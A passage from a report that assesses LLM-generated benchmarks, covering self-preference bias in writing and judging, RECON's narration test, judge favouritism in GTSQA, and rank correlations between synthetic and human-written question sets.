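| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Judging increased the bias for all three models, most of all for Claude. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias from writing to repetitive texts. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated phrases so often that the researchers counted them as degenerate, and each model translated its own degenerate texts better than the other models did.

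Models write much more varied English, so the effect is probably smaller in the benchmarks this report covers. But there is little direct evidence for this, because Xu and colleagues avoided widely used languages, where all three models translate almost perfectly and so differences are hard to measure.

### RECON's test for an advantage from narration

RECON provides evidence from English documents. Models from four families took turns writing up the case files, so Moharir and colleagues could compare a model's accuracy on files from its own family with its accuracy on the rest. They then shuffled the labels of the cases 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a gap at least as large:

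| Model | Gap in favour of its own family's files | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +1.3 points | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.3 points | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −5.7 points | 0.47 |

They conclude that there is no systematic advantage. But with only 24 case files, which vary widely in difficulty, the test could detect only a very large one. The probabilities imply that a gap would have to be very roughly 15 to 25 points to count as significant, and none of these models gets more than 23% of the questions right overall. The result is compatible with no bias and also with a fairly large one. A small bias is more plausible, since the models control only the wording, which contributed little to the bias in *Silencer*. A better test would have several models write up the same case, so that differences in difficulty cancel out.

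Moharir and colleagues also had both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade each free-form answer, and averaged their verdicts to get the score. On 100 answers, the two models agreed with human labels 91% and 90% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 86% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash still grades its own answers, but only 240 of the 1,604 questions are free-form, so a moderate bias would hardly change the totals.

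The GTSQA results may show favouritism by the judge. When Cattaneo and colleagues replaced exact match with GPT-5-mini as judge, the ranking stayed the same, but the closed-book scores of the three OpenAI models rose by 4.8 to 5.0 points and those of the three models from Meta and Mistral by 2.8 to 3.9. GPT-4o-mini gained 4.8 points and Mistral Large only 3.0, although their original scores were similar. The judge may favour answers from OpenAI models, or those models may phrase more of their correct answers differently from Wikidata.

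### Comparing rankings with human-written questions

Even a biased benchmark can be useful if it ranks models in the right order. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tested this using 12 datasets with human-written questions, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They had language models write new questions about samples of the same source texts, then compared how 13 models ranked on the human-written and model-written questions.

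Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. These are some of the results:

| Who wrote the new questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models together | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
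| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

When five models write the questions, a model's rank typically shifts by between one and two places with multiple choice and by about three with open-ended questions, which is a lot in a list of 13. Majurski and Matuszek write that their findings don't depend on the format, but agreement was higher for multiple choice with 10 of the 13 writers when each was used alone. The choice of writer also matters, and a stronger model doesn't always write better questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such detailed questions that nearly every model got almost all of them right, which makes a ranking meaningless.

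The 0.91 may be somewhat too high. Most of the human-written questions had no wrong options, so a language model added some, and both sets therefore contain model-written options. The model also reworded the human-written questions to make sense without the source text. The tested models range from 3 billion parameters to some of the largest available in early 2025, and almost any reasonable test can tell those apart. Ranking five leading models correctly is much harder, and Majurski and Matuszek say their method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

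In another test, they had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b write questions from textbooks on six subjects covered by MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The rank correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.83, although the new questions covered different topics within each subject. The researchers checked 120 of the new questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had a correct answer.

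Agreement between synthetic and human-written questions also depends on how the ranked systems differ. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) compares systems that search for documents before answering. The two sets of questions mostly ranked the systems alike when they used the same answering model and differed only in their search settings, but the rankings were inconsistent when the answering models differed. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions, and their style may have favoured it. The inconsistency may also have arisen because the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than the human-written ones. A builder can therefore trust a synthetic set more for choosing search settings than for choosing a model.

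### How GTSQA ranks retrievers

GTSQA ranks search methods, which should make it less vulnerable to this kind of bias, but its ranking differs sharply from those of older datasets. The table shows how often five systems found at least one right answer, with GPT-4o-mini always giving the final answer:

| System | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | 92.2% | 75.8% | 49.9% |
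| SubgraphRAG | 90.5% | 63.5% | 61.6% |
| PoG | 87.3% | 75.0% | 32.9% |
| RoG | 85.7% | 62.6% | 57.6% |
| ToG | 82.6% | 68.5% | 45.7% |

PoG ranks second on ComplexWebQuestions and last on GTSQA. GTSQA's rank correlation with the older datasets is 0.3 for WebQSP and −0.6 for ComplexWebQuestions. These figures are very uncertain because they cover only five systems, and the rank correlation between the two older datasets is itself only 0.5.

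Cattaneo and colleagues offer several explanations. No WebQSP question needs more than two hops, and about two-thirds need only one. PoG does well on such questions but often stops searching too early on questions that need more hops. In this comparison, GCR follows paths of at most two hops because longer ones took too much computing time, but more than 30% of the GTSQA test questions need at least three. For ComplexWebQuestions, researchers commonly search a reduced graph that reaches only two hops from the seed entities, although some questions need four. Many of the gold answers in the older benchmarks are also wrong.

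These explanations are plausible, and the first two fit the results by question type. They also mean that the GTSQA ranking partly reflects its builders' choice to give long and complicated questions much more weight in the test set than in the training set. A test with more one-hop questions would narrow the gaps and might change the order. Because the older datasets are so faulty, the disagreement doesn't show whether GTSQA is right or wrong.

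### Transfer to human-written questions

Cattaneo and colleagues also compared GTSQA with Mintaka, a set of human-written questions that systems can answer from Wikidata. They trained two retrievers on GTSQA, on Mintaka, or on GTSQA followed by a tenth of Mintaka's training questions, and tested them all on Mintaka. GPT-5-mini gave the final answers, and got 79.1% right without a retriever:

| Retriever | Trained on GTSQA only | GTSQA, then a tenth of Mintaka | Trained on Mintaka |
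|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphRAG | 85.8% | 86.0% | 86.1% |
| RoG | 79.7% | 79.4% | 79.9% |

SubgraphRAG does almost as well after training on GTSQA as after training on Mintaka itself. GPT-5-mini alone already gets 79.1%, so it is fairer to compare the gains over that score, which are 6.7 points with GTSQA training and 7.0 with Mintaka training. Training on GTSQA therefore provides about 96% of the benefit. RoG adds less than a point whichever dataset it is trained on, so we can conclude little from its result.

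This is good evidence that training on GTSQA helps a retriever with real questions. It is weaker evidence that GTSQA measures systems correctly, because a dataset can be useful for training and still be biased as a test. Suppose GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions, used phrasing that other OpenAI models understand especially well. A retriever could still learn from those questions which triples to look for, and its Mintaka score would be just as high, but GTSQA would overrate OpenAI's models. Scattered errors may also do little harm in training but distort a close comparison between two systems.

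Comparing how two benchmarks rank the same systems tests the measurement more directly. SubgraphRAG beats RoG on both GTSQA and Mintaka, but two benchmarks would rank a pair of systems in the same order half the time by chance. A much better test would be to run all five systems on Mintaka and compare them separately for each number of hops.
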